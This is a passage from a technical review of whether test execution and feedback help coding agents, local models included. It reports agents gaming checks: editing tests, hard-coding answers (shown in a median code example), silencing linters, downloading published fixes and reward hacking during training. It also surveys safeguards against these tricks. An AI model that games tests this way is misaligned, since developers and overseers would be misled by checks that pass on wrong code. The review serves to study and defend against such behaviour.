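| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a test file | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no test files | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
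| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no test files | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in the number of solved tasks is statistically significant. GPT-5.2's total stayed the same because it solved 27 new tasks and no longer solved 27 others, and rerunning the old prompt might have changed the results of about as many. The "before" runs came from a public archive, and some used a slightly different version of the harness. Agents could also still run existing tests and short commands, so the results apply to test files, not to execution in general.

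Both open-weight models solved a few fewer tasks, and the data are consistent with losses of up to about 6 points. Someone running a model on a laptop might accept a loss of 2 or 3 points if the model had to read half as much text, but this is less attractive with a fast cloud model.

The contents of the test files help explain why they matter so little. In a typical task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 statements that print a value and 5 that check one. Print statements don't test whether a value is right, so the model has to judge that itself. Agents ran their test files an average of 6.5 times on tasks they failed and 4.8 times on tasks they solved, probably because they kept trying when nothing worked.

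Better tests may help more than additional ones. *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026) describes a harness that makes the model work out the inputs and expected outputs before it writes a test. This step raised MiniMax-M3's resolve rate from 61 to 68 percent on a sample of SWE-bench Pro tasks. Developers can also train a model to write better tests.

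### Tests the project already has

A project's existing tests don't share the model's misunderstandings, because the model did not write them. Their main drawback is that a large project has thousands, most of them irrelevant to any one bug. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) tested a program that picks out a small, relevant set. With this set in place of its default tests, Agentless solved 2.4 to 4.1 percent more tasks. When the harness also had newly generated tests that reproduced the bug, the improvement was 9.4 to 12.9 percent. The harness selected and supplied these tests, whereas Lin and colleagues' agents had to choose their own.

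Existing tests can also help locate a fault. The method in *IssueExec* (2026) finds tests related to a bug report, runs them and traces which code they use. Without the tests, its score for finding the right place dropped by about 13 points for files, 10 for modules and 13 for functions. This seems to contradict Lin and colleagues, who found that running code did not help agents find the bug. But their strong agents nearly always found the right file when they solved the task, while the local model usually failed to find it on the tasks it got wrong. A harness that traces the tests itself might therefore help a local model more than permission to run them does, although this is untested.

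Existing tests are useful partly for the information they contain. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* gave agents a series of requests on the same project, with the tests for earlier requests either visible or hidden. Visible tests raised the scores of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 by 4 to 5 points. The tests protected earlier work, but they also showed the agent which names and conventions the next request relied on. Technical problems during the runs made the results for two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, unusable.

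Coding agents sometimes make needless edits even when an existing test shows that the bug is gone. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), agents received reports of bugs that developers had already fixed, so the right response was to change nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone in 65.0 percent of cases without such a test and 72.7 percent with one. GPT-5.4 mini rose from 60.5 to 70.0 percent.

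### Local models building firmware

Tests can help more when an agent is building something new, because it has no working version to read. García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development*, tested 2026 local models on this kind of task. The agents wrote control software for the ESP32, a small chip used in devices, from a plain-text description. In the easiest of the five tasks, the software must switch a pump on when a tank's level falls below 30, switch it off when the level rises above 80, and leave it as it was between those levels. It must also switch the pump off if the sensor stops sending readings.

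The experiment used an emulated chip and simulated equipment, with four levels of feedback:

- **None.** The agent submitted once and had no testing tools.
- **Own checks.** It could build the software, write tests and run everything in the emulator, then submit once.
- **Pass or fail.** It could also resubmit, and learned each time only whether the hidden tests passed.
- **Details.** It could resubmit and saw which hidden tests had failed and how.

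Each model attempted each task three times at each level. The five local models were 4-bit versions of Qwen3.5 running on one RTX 4090 graphics card. The table shows passes out of 15.

| Model | None | Own checks | Pass or fail | Details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10 | 8 | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 8 | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 4 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
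| Qwen3.5 9B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agents' own checks barely helped, much as in the bug-repair experiment. The seven models together passed 37 of 105 runs without them and 39 with them. Detailed feedback from the hidden tests raised the total to 56, and local models accounted for nearly all of that gain. GPT-5.4's lead over Qwen3.5 35B-A3B shrank from 9 runs to 4, and its lead over the 27B model from 5 to 2.

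This is the clearest case so far of test feedback narrowing the gap, but the feedback came from the same tests that graded the work. A developer can provide such feedback only by writing thorough tests before the agent starts, which is a good part of the job. GPT-5.4 passed 13 of 15 runs without feedback, so it had almost no room to improve and might also have gained on harder tasks. With 15 runs per cell, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 45 points or more. García-Carrasco and colleagues also switched off reasoning in the local models, which may have lowered their scores.

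When the models relied on their own checks, the weaker ones tested more often. GPT-5.4 tested its software 2.6 times per run, Qwen3.5 27B 12 times and the 9B model 38 times. An agent that runs many tests can still easily miss a case, for example by checking that the pump turns on below 30 and off above 80 but never trying a level in between, where the pump should stay as it was.

### Finite-element programs

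Finite element analysis calculates how a structure behaves under load by dividing it into many small pieces. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) tested six models on 17 finite element programming tasks, each with a detailed description of the function to write. Each model attempted every task five times in each of three setups. In a single pass, the model wrote its answer without running anything. SimpleAgent, a minimal harness, let it run Python code and revise its answer before submitting. OpenHands gave it a full set of tools and internet access. The table shows the share of correct programs.

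| Model | Kind | Single pass | SimpleAgent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 78.8% | 85.9% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 68.2% | 75.3% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Closed | 54.1% | 57.6% | 56.5% |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 62.4% | 72.9% | 52.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 57.6% | 60.0% | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Open-weight | 32.9% | 65.9% | 44.7% |

Execution narrowed the average gap between open-weight and closed models in SimpleAgent but widened it in OpenHands. In SimpleAgent, the three open-weight models gained an average of 15 points, against 6 for the closed ones. Every model improved there, and DeepSeek V4 Flash improved most, doubling its score and cutting its gap to Opus 5 from 46 points to 20. In OpenHands, the average gains were 1 point for the open-weight models and 7.5 for the closed ones.

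One reason is that longer runs can reach the token or time limit. This happened in 83 of 510 OpenHands runs, compared with 9 in SimpleAgent. Kimi K3 solved one task in all five single passes but ran out of tokens in all five OpenHands attempts. An agent can also revise its work many times, while a single pass gets one try, so the gains reflect extra attempts as well as feedback. Some OpenHands runs downloaded files from the public repository of the benchmark's earlier version, which could have inflated their scores.

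Google's Gemma 4 31B and Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B are small enough to run locally. They scored 52.9 and 40.0 percent, but Hamdi and colleagues ran them only in a single pass, so the study does not show how much execution would help them. A separate evaluation suggests they would write poor tests. A generated test counted as good only if it accepted a correct program and rejected faulty ones. The average share of good tests was 34.7 percent for Gemma, 47.5 percent for Muse Glimmer and 82.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.1, the best model at writing the programs, reached only 49.9 percent, so size and cost do not explain all of the differences.

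Hamdi and colleagues also examined the 249 agent runs that submitted an incorrect program. AI judges found that the agent had left relevant cases untested in 73 percent of these runs, and that the test contained the same mistake as the program in 28.5 percent. Kimi K3, for example, misread one material property and used the wrong meaning in both its code and its tests' expected results.

Having one model write the code and another test it may reduce this problem. When GPT-6 Astra wrote the code and Fable 5.1 tested it without seeing the source, 92.9 percent of the programs were correct, compared with 82.4 percent for Astra and 87.1 percent for Fable in a single pass. Neither model was tested alone with the ability to run code, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from separating the roles.

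Open-weight models also benefit from running code in machine learning work. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) reports that GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 did much better when they could explore the data and run code than when they had to write a complete program from a single prompt. Access to the data probably accounts for some of that improvement.

### Do stronger models use execution better?

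Running code should matter most when a model cannot rely on what it remembers. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, tested six agents on four deliberately odd languages. These included Brainfuck, whose programs consist of single symbols that move a pointer through memory, and Befunge-98, whose programs run across a two-dimensional grid. Each language had 80 simple problems, such as sorting a list. Agents could run their code as often as they liked and had three submissions to the hidden tests.

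| Agent | Odd languages, average | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.9% | 79.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.3% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 32.5% | 73.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.7% | 73.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.3% | 76.8% |

Kimi K2.5, the only open-weight model in the comparison, was 3 points behind Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified and 76 points behind on the odd languages. Both models could run code without limit, so being able to run code was not enough to close the gap.

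The strongest agents mostly wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code, then ran the result and corrected the generator. When Sharma and colleagues forbade this, Opus 4.6 solved 27 Brainfuck problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79.

They also varied how many times three Claude agents could run their code on each problem, from three runs to no limit. More runs helped Opus 4.6 in both Brainfuck and Befunge-98, but helped Sonnet 4.6 only in Befunge-98. Haiku 4.5 solved almost nothing however many runs it had. Every agent had at least three runs, so the experiment measures the benefit of extra runs, not the benefit of being able to run code at all.

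Sharma and colleagues then tried giving weaker agents the winning strategy. One version added written advice, drawn mainly from Opus 4.6's logs, to use a generator, build reusable parts and test them. The other also supplied working helper code for such generators, but no solved problems. The table shows problems solved out of 80.

| Agent | Brainfuck: alone | With advice | With helper code | Befunge-98: alone | With advice | With helper code |
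|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Advice barely helped, so the weaker agents probably already had the idea. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini could not build the tools it required, but did well when given them. The experiment included no open-weight models, but the result suggests that a local agent would gain more from a project's working test scripts and helper functions than from instructions to test carefully.

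The firmware results seem to show the opposite, since the local models gained more from feedback than GPT-5.4 did. The kind of feedback may explain the difference. In the odd languages, an agent saw only the raw output of its own program and had to work out what was wrong and what to try next, which strong models do better. In the firmware experiment, the local models improved most when someone else's tests showed exactly what had failed. A model can be too weak for even that kind of feedback to help. Qwen3.5 2B failed all 60 of its firmware runs, and when it had only its own checks it made nearly 1,000 tool calls per run.

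## What can a passing check miss?

Few projects have tests as thorough as those in the firmware experiment. An agent can pass a project's tests, type checker and linter with code that is wrong, with tests it has edited, or with a working change that the maintainers would reject. A feedback loop makes this worse, because the agent retries until the checks pass, whether or not the code is correct.

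### Tests that cover too little

Even tests that developers wrote for a specific bug accept some wrong fixes. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) audits agents' changes that had passed the benchmark's tests, using a tool called PatchDiff to flag those that behaved differently from the human fix. The researchers checked 77 of the flagged changes by hand, about 30 percent of them, and judged 22 wrong. If the others contain errors at the same rate, about 11 percent of all passing changes are wrong, and the agents' resolve rates are 6.4 points too high on average. Running all of the developers' tests would have missed half of the 22 wrong changes.

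The problem grows with the size of the program. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a parser for a data format to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests for each feature, while hidden tests combined those features. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test runs a query that does both.

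Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests were often far lower, by 43 to 48 points for Claude Code. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. More rounds of work did not remove the gap and in several settings widened it.

In *SpecBench*, weaker models had larger gaps. This is a concern for local agents, but the harness may explain part of the trend, because the open-weight models ran in OpenCode and the others ran in Codex or Claude Code. *SpecBench* calls the whole gap reward hacking, which means earning credit for a task without doing what it asks. Much of the gap was probably incomplete work, such as features that ran separately but did not share data.

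Tests can also reject correct code, as many in the original SWE-bench did. In July 2026 OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended in February, and judged about 30 percent of its tasks broken. OpenAI explains that developers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests can reject other valid solutions. An agent that cannot pass such a test honestly may write code just to pass it.

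### Code written for the check

Suppose the model in the earlier `median` example cannot work out why the test with four numbers fails. It could write this:

```python
def median(values: list[float]) -> float:
    """Return the middle value, or the mean of the two middle values."""
    if values == [4, 1, 3, 2]:
        return 2.5
    return sorted(values)[len(values) // 2]
```

Ruff, mypy and both tests pass, but `median([1, 2, 3, 4])` returns 3 instead of 2.5, even though one of the tests uses the same four numbers in a different order. On a larger scale, one *SpecBench* agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs in a table instead of compiling anything.

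Linters are even easier to satisfy. In the first version of `median`, the line `ordered = sorted(value)` used an undefined name. Adding the comment `# noqa: F821` there stops Ruff from reporting the error, but the function still crashes. `# type: ignore` does the same for mypy, and an agent can also switch off a rule in the project's settings. These comments have legitimate uses, so a harness cannot simply forbid them. An agent can also delete the flagged code, which is why Wynter counted a repair only if the new feature survived. *SpecBench* measures only how agents do on tests, so it does not show how often they silence warnings.

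### Tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating

It is hard to tell from a passing test whether an agent cheated. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by changing tests so that they contradict the task description. In the "one-off" version, one test expects a wrong value. In the "conflicting" version, two tests require different results for the same input. An honest agent fails either version, so the pass rate is the cheating rate. The benchmark includes 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems.

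The prompt told agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone and stop if a test was wrong. GPT-5 still passed 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9 percent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Zhong and colleagues found four methods:

- editing the tests
- returning a fixed answer for the test's input, as in the `median` example
- counting calls, so that the same input gives a different result the second time
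- redefining equality, as when GPT-5 created a value that counted as equal to any text

Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used all four methods.

Agents cheated more when they could submit several times and see which tests had failed. Their cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks rose from 33 to 38 percent, while their average score on the ordinary tasks rose from 80 to 83 percent. Contradictory tests are rare in real projects, so these cheating rates do not predict how often an agent cheats in daily work. But Zhong and colleagues also found agents editing tests and hard-coding answers on the ordinary tasks, where an honest solution existed.

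Stricter prompts and an option to stop and ask for a human both reduced cheating. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, the strictest prompt cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92 to 1 percent. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, a strict prompt lowered it only from 66 to 54 percent, but letting the agent stop and ask for a human lowered it further, to 9 percent. The same option cut the rate for OpenAI's o3 from 49 to 12 percent and had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

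### Do local models cheat more than frontier models?

No study seems to have directly compared how often current local and frontier models cheat on real projects, and the indirect evidence conflicts. On *ImpossibleBench*, more capable models generally cheated more. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports that the local model gpt-oss-20b cheated on 3 percent of the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks, close to GPT-5's 2.9 percent, though the two experiments used different setups. After training in environments that rewarded cheating, gpt-oss-20b's rate rose to 38 percent.

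Other tests suggest that how a developer trains a model matters more than its size. Thaman (2026) measured how often 13 models took shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. The rates ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. On the machine-learning tasks in *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), two large open-weight models cheated most. GLM-5.2 averaged 1.6 instances per run and Kimi K3 averaged 0.8, compared with 0.3 and 0.1 for two GPT models. The two open-weight models nearly always cheated by writing training data based on the test questions they had got wrong.

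Looking up the published fix is another form of cheating, and it isn't limited to one type of model either. Before Liu and Han blocked internet access, the Qwen and DeepSeek models did this constantly and the Claude models almost never did. But Naman Jain of the software company Cursor reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in 63 percent of its successful SWE-bench Pro runs.

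Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* charts a reward-hacking rate for each agent, the share of all attempts that had a pass revoked for breaking the rules. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, an AI judge reads the log of every passing attempt and looks for edited tests, copied solutions and answers the agent never computed. On FrontierCode, a scanner and a judge mainly look for access to the original solution. Because these checks differ, Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* advises comparing rates only within one benchmark.

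Even within one benchmark, the rate can understate how often a weak model cheats, because it counts cheating only in attempts that pass. An agent that passes 60 percent of its attempts and cheats in a tenth of those passes has a rate of 6 percent, while one that passes 10 percent and cheats in a third of those has a rate of about 3 percent. The better-supported concern about local models is that more of their passing code is wrong, whether or not they cheat.

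### Working code that a maintainer would refuse

Correct code can still not belong in a project. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted years earlier, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They would have accepted only 68 percent of the human fixes, and METR scaled the agents' results to that baseline.

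The maintainers would have refused about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. After the scaling, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 24 points below the test score. Some changes did not fix the bug or broke other code. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, a particular weakness of GPT-5. The agents could not respond to the reviewers' comments, as a human contributor would, so the study does not show that they were incapable of acceptable work. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may do better.

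METR tested no local models. FrontierCode offers the nearest evidence because it uses a maintainer-written rubric alongside hidden tests. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the rubric covers clean style and project conventions as well as correct behaviour. Qwen4-35B-A3B's low score on version 2.0 may therefore partly reflect untidy code, though the overall score does not separate untidy code from incorrect behaviour.

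### Mistakes that later work builds on

A wrong change does more damage when the agent's next task depends on it. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* tested this with 280 chains of 20 requests each, taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agent handled each request in a new conversation, starting from the code it had left after the previous one. Hidden tests graded every step, but the agent did not see the results. A chain counted as complete if the final code passed all the hidden tests.

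| Model | Next request, on human-written code | Next request, on its own verified code | Chains completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.5% | 95.9% | 66.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.2% | 94.0% | 53.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (open-weight) | 94.7% | 95.0% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 95.1% | 94.6% | 44.2% |

The ten agents completed about 95 percent of single requests but only 51 percent of chains. The quality of their code was not the main reason, since once hidden tests had confirmed earlier work, agents did on average only 1 point worse on their own code than on human code. Seeing the earlier requests' tests helped two models by 4 to 5 points, about equally on both kinds of code, so it did not narrow that gap.

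Unnoticed mistakes caused most of the harm. After an unnoticed mistake, the next request failed 18 percentage points more often on average. This was partly because the requests that followed a mistake were harder, but the same requests failed 9 to 19 points less often when the agents started from the developers' code. The agents' own tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake.

If each request succeeds independently 95 percent of the time, an agent gets all 20 requests in a chain right 36 percent of the time. At 85 percent per request, that falls to 4 percent. A local agent that is somewhat less reliable on each request could therefore be much less reliable over a day's work, unless someone checks each step.

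### What each safeguard catches

| Fault | Locked test files and settings | Held-back tests | Mutation testing | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests cover too little | No | Yes, if they cover the missing case | Often | Sometimes |
| Code fitted to the visible tests | No | Yes | Rarely | Usually |
| Edited or deleted tests | Yes | Yes, if the code is wrong | No | Usually |
| Silenced warnings | Only if the settings changed | Only if the code fails | No | Usually |
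| Working code that breaks the project's conventions | No | No | No | Yes |

Locking the tests is the easiest of these. Before each check, the harness can restore the test files and linter settings from the last version the developer approved. Zhong and colleagues found this particularly effective against Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but it doesn't stop a model from adding special cases to the code. Ruff also has an option to ignore `# noqa` comments, so a final check can show the warnings they silenced.

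Held-back tests work like a benchmark's hidden tests. Hiding all the tests cut cheating on *ImpossibleBench* to nearly zero, but it also lowered scores on ordinary tasks, so it makes sense to hide only some. If the harness returns the details of a held-back failure, the agent can fit its code to that test too. It is safer to report only that something failed. The outside check in *BOBA* did this, and chain completion rose from 51 to 59 percent. Naming the failing tests worked better, but it revealed them to the agent.

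*EvilGenie* (2025), another test of cheating on LiveCodeBench problems, found that held-back tests added little to an AI judge's verdict. That is probably because the programs were short. On *ImpossibleBench*, AI judges caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on short problems but only 42 to 65 percent on SWE-bench tasks, so held-back tests should help more on longer programs.

Mutation testing checks the tests. A tool makes a small deliberate error in working code and runs the tests. If they all still pass, they have missed the error. In the correct `median` function, the tool might change the `/ 2` for even-length lists to `* 2`. If the project tested only the list of three numbers, the tests would still pass, and the developer would know to add a test with an even-length list. The method cannot reveal a case that the code ignores, such as the empty list. It would not expose the special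 case for `[4, 1, 3, 2]` either, because changing that line makes a test fail. Testing 200 such errors at 10 seconds per run takes about 33 minutes, but it needs no model, so a laptop can do it overnight.

Only a person who knows the project can reliably judge whether a change belongs in it, and even METR's maintainers disagreed with past decisions on about a third of the human-written fixes. A second AI model is a poor substitute. In *BOBA*, ten models reviewed finished code and were right 53 percent of the time. The lenient ones accepted 77 to 95 percent of the wrong implementations, and the strict ones rejected 41 to 58 percent of the correct ones. A person reviewing a local agent's work can start with changes to tests, new suppression comments and hard-coded values that also appear in the tests, all of which are visible in the diff.

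## Can small models be trained to use feedback better?

Besides adding the safeguards above, a developer can train the model itself on programming tasks that end in a test result. This training has added roughly 6 to 11 points to a 35-billion-parameter model's scores on SWE-bench Verified. It has also improved models 30 to 80 times that size.

### From a test result to a training signal

The developer starts with a task that a computer can grade. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the usual parts: a problem statement, a runnable copy of the project, a reference solution, and a verifier, which is a script that checks whether an attempt succeeded. These are packaged in a container image so that every attempt starts from the same state. The model attempts the task in a harness, and the verifier runs the tests on the resulting code.

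The simplest way to use test results is to train a model to imitate the runs that passed. Together AI's *coderforge preview* describes 258,000 runs by a 480-billion-parameter Qwen model on 51,000 tasks. Together AI kept the 155,000 runs that passed the tests. A much smaller model can learn from runs like these.

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts. The simplest reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail, which is what *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes for a 14-billion-parameter model trained on about 280 SWE-bench tasks. Many methods have the model attempt each task several times and compare the attempts:

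advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each passing attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. Training then makes the tokens the model wrote in passing attempts more likely and those in failing attempts less likely. It skips the command output because the model did not write it.

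When all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. If each attempt passes with probability *p*, the probability of this is *p*^8 + (1 − *p*)^8. That is 66 percent for a small model that solves a task 5 percent of the time, and under 2 percent for a stronger model that solves it 40 percent of the time. Weak models therefore learn from hard tasks much less often than strong models do.

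Developers can get around this by choosing tasks to suit the model. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) started with 36,884 candidate tasks and kept 2,699, mainly those that a similar model had solved in one to three of four attempts. Training on a random sample of the unscreened tasks instead did not improve the model.

Partial credit also helps. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) sets the reward to the share of the requested checks that pass, so an attempt that passes 3 of 12 earns 0.25. If the change breaks any existing test, the reward is zero.

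Very few users could do this kind of training at home. In 2025 Together AI trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on 4,500 tasks, which took 64 data-centre GPUs six days. Local users mostly benefit when a developer does the training and releases the model.

### How Alibaba trained Qwen3-Coder-Next

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (March 2026) describes this kind of training on a very large scale for an 80-billion-parameter model. Alibaba's Qwen team made the training tasks in two ways.

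It built 807,693 tasks from GitHub pull requests, which are changes that developers propose to a project. The team split each pull request into the faulty code, the fix and the tests. An AI agent then built a runnable environment and a verification script that had to tell the faulty code from the fixed code. Some agents took shortcuts and wrote scripts that checked very little, so the team added automatic filters and trained a separate model for the job.

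The other 851,898 tasks began as working code. The team planted bugs in it, some written by a model and others made by fixed rules, and kept only the bugs that made previously passing tests fail. A model then wrote a report for each bug, and the team removed the tests that exposed the bug so that the agent could not read them.

To produce training data, the team had a larger Qwen model attempt the tasks in six harnesses, then discarded runs that failed, ended abruptly or contained malformed tool calls. It added the remaining runs to a training set of trillions of tokens, mostly ordinary code and text. After further training the model on verified runs, the team used reinforcement learning on software tasks to train a copy of it. Finally, the team trained one model to reproduce the skills of this copy and several other specialists.

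Training has no separate stage for error recovery. The larger model's runs, which the model trains on, include examples where a command fails and a later one succeeds. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends mainly on whether the task ends up solved, so an agent that fails a test at turn 20 and fixes the code by turn 60 still earns it. The team subtracted reward when a run exceeded the turn limit and penalised the tokens of malformed tool calls. The average run grew from 50 turns to 130 during reinforcement learning.

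The agents also learned to cheat by reconnecting to GitHub and downloading the real fix, even though the team had removed the project's later history from the environment. The team then had to make the harness block any command that combined the project's address with a download tool, and show the agent the reason.

The Qwen team concludes that more agent training, "rather than model size alone", is a key driver of coding ability. Scores on Aider Polyglot give this some support. Qwen3-Coder-Next scores 66.2 percent, while Qwen3-Next, the general model of the same size that it was built from, scores 52.9. But Qwen3-Coder-Next was also trained on about 600 billion tokens of whole-project code, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of that code from the effect of the executable tasks.

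Model size still seems to matter on harder tasks. Qwen3-Coder-Next trailed Claude Opus 4.5 by 7 to 8 points on SWE-bench Verified, depending on the harness, but by 9 to 12 on SWE-Bench Pro and 21 to 24 in two setups of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Its developers acknowledge that it still trails on large, complex tasks and say it may need more turns to solve them.

### More checking, little more recovery

Alibaba Cloud says one aim of this training is recovery from execution failures, but a resolve rate can't show whether a model recovers better or just makes fewer mistakes. Du and colleagues examined the runs themselves while training the local model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

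In OpenHands, the share of runs in which the agent reread a file after editing it rose from 73.6 to 98.1 percent. The agent also looked at 6.9 files before its first edit, up from 3.5. Among runs in which a command failed, the share that still solved the task rose only from 63.9 to 66.8 percent. The model had seen these tasks in training, so even this small gain may overstate the improvement.

The failures on SWE-bench Verified changed as well:

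| Outcome in OpenHands (share of 500 tasks) | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 63.8% | 68.6% |
| Edited the right file but did not solve the task | 26.2% | 21.8% |
| Edited the wrong file | 6.4% | 3.0% |
| Repeated itself until the budget ran out | 1.6% | 5.4% |

Training halved the wrong-file failures but more than tripled the loops. The average run also grew from 47 turns to 83, which means more waiting on a laptop. Runs probably grew because the reward counted only success, which did little to discourage long runs. But when Mehta and colleagues trained a much larger model, its median run on the DeepSWE benchmark fell from 150 steps to 98.

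### One agent to test and another to repair

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *EXECCRITIC*, separately trained a test agent and a repair agent, both copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The test agent reads the bug report and the original code, and writes a test without seeing any attempted fix. The harness accepts the test only if it fails on the original code, then locks it. The repair agent writes a fix, sees the result of the locked test, and can revise up to five times. If the test agent produces no acceptable test in five tries, the first fix goes straight to the official tests.

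A valid test must fail on the faulty code and pass on the human fix, which neither agent sees. Failing on the faulty code isn't enough, since a test that makes an absurd demand also fails. Before training, the Qwen model wrote a valid test for only 22.2 percent of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. Training it to imitate 5,000 runs by a stronger DeepSeek model raised this to 39.6 percent, and doubling the number of runs brought no further gain. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 62.2 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 87.8 percent without any of this training.

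During reinforcement learning, a valid test earned a higher reward if it could separate correct fixes from wrong ones. For example, earlier attempts at a task might leave three correct fixes and five wrong ones. A test that accepts all three correct fixes and rejects three of the wrong ones has a balanced accuracy of (1 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 0.8, which earns a reward of 0.5. Only a test that sorts all eight correctly earns the full 1.0.

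The repair agent received a reward of 1.5 for solving a task on the first attempt, 1.0 for solving it after feedback and at most 0.2 for a usable fix that failed. Without the first-attempt bonus, a model could learn to submit a careless draft and wait for the error message. Removing the bonus lowered the resolve rate by about 2 points before feedback and 1 point after it.

### What better tests are worth

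This table shows resolve rates on SWE-bench Verified after the repair agent used tests from different sources, with each rate averaged over three repair runs.

| Source of the test | Untrained repair agent | Trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained Qwen test agent | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained Qwen test agent | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| The benchmark's own hidden tests | 69.4% | 77.6% |

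The untrained model's tests lowered the resolve rate by almost 4 points for both repair agents, presumably because an agent that had a correct fix kept revising it to satisfy a wrong test. Training the test agent turned that loss into a gain. The trained repair agent's resolve rate was 8 points higher with the trained test agent's tests than with the untrained model's.

The last row uses the hidden tests, which Tao and colleagues call the oracle condition. No real user has these tests, but they show how much a correct test could add. The trained repair agent solved 5 percentage points more tasks with them than with the trained test agent's tests. It still failed on more than a fifth of the tasks, so better tests alone would not bring this model near 100 percent.

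Tao and colleagues also compared three versions of the repair agent, trained with generated tests, with one hidden test per task, or in the standard way without feedback. On the benchmark, all three used tests from the trained test agent.

| Feedback during repair training | Solved before feedback | Solved after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7% | 70.3% |
| Generated tests | 67.6% | 70.9% |
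| Oracle tests | 68.3% | 72.6% |

Oracle training finished 1.7 points ahead of training with generated tests, or about eight tasks in 500. The gap is small enough that repeating the training might change it, but an advantage for oracle training makes sense. A wrong test rewards the model for revisions that do not fix the bug, and hidden tests, which come with the real fix, are much more likely to be right. For training a small model, tasks with reliable human-written tests are probably more useful than the same number with generated tests.

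In the first row of that table, most of the model's improvement came from writing better first fixes, and a smaller part came from using feedback better. Standard training raised the resolve rate from 61.2 to 68.7 percent before the agent received any feedback. Practice at revising with oracle tests added 2.3 points to the final result.

One focused test may also not be enough for larger tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 0.7 points from its own tests and 11.8 from the hidden ones. A typical SWE-Bench Pro task has three failing hidden tests that the fix must make pass, compared with one on SWE-bench Verified, so a test of a single behaviour can easily miss the others.

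### Models that have seen only agent runs

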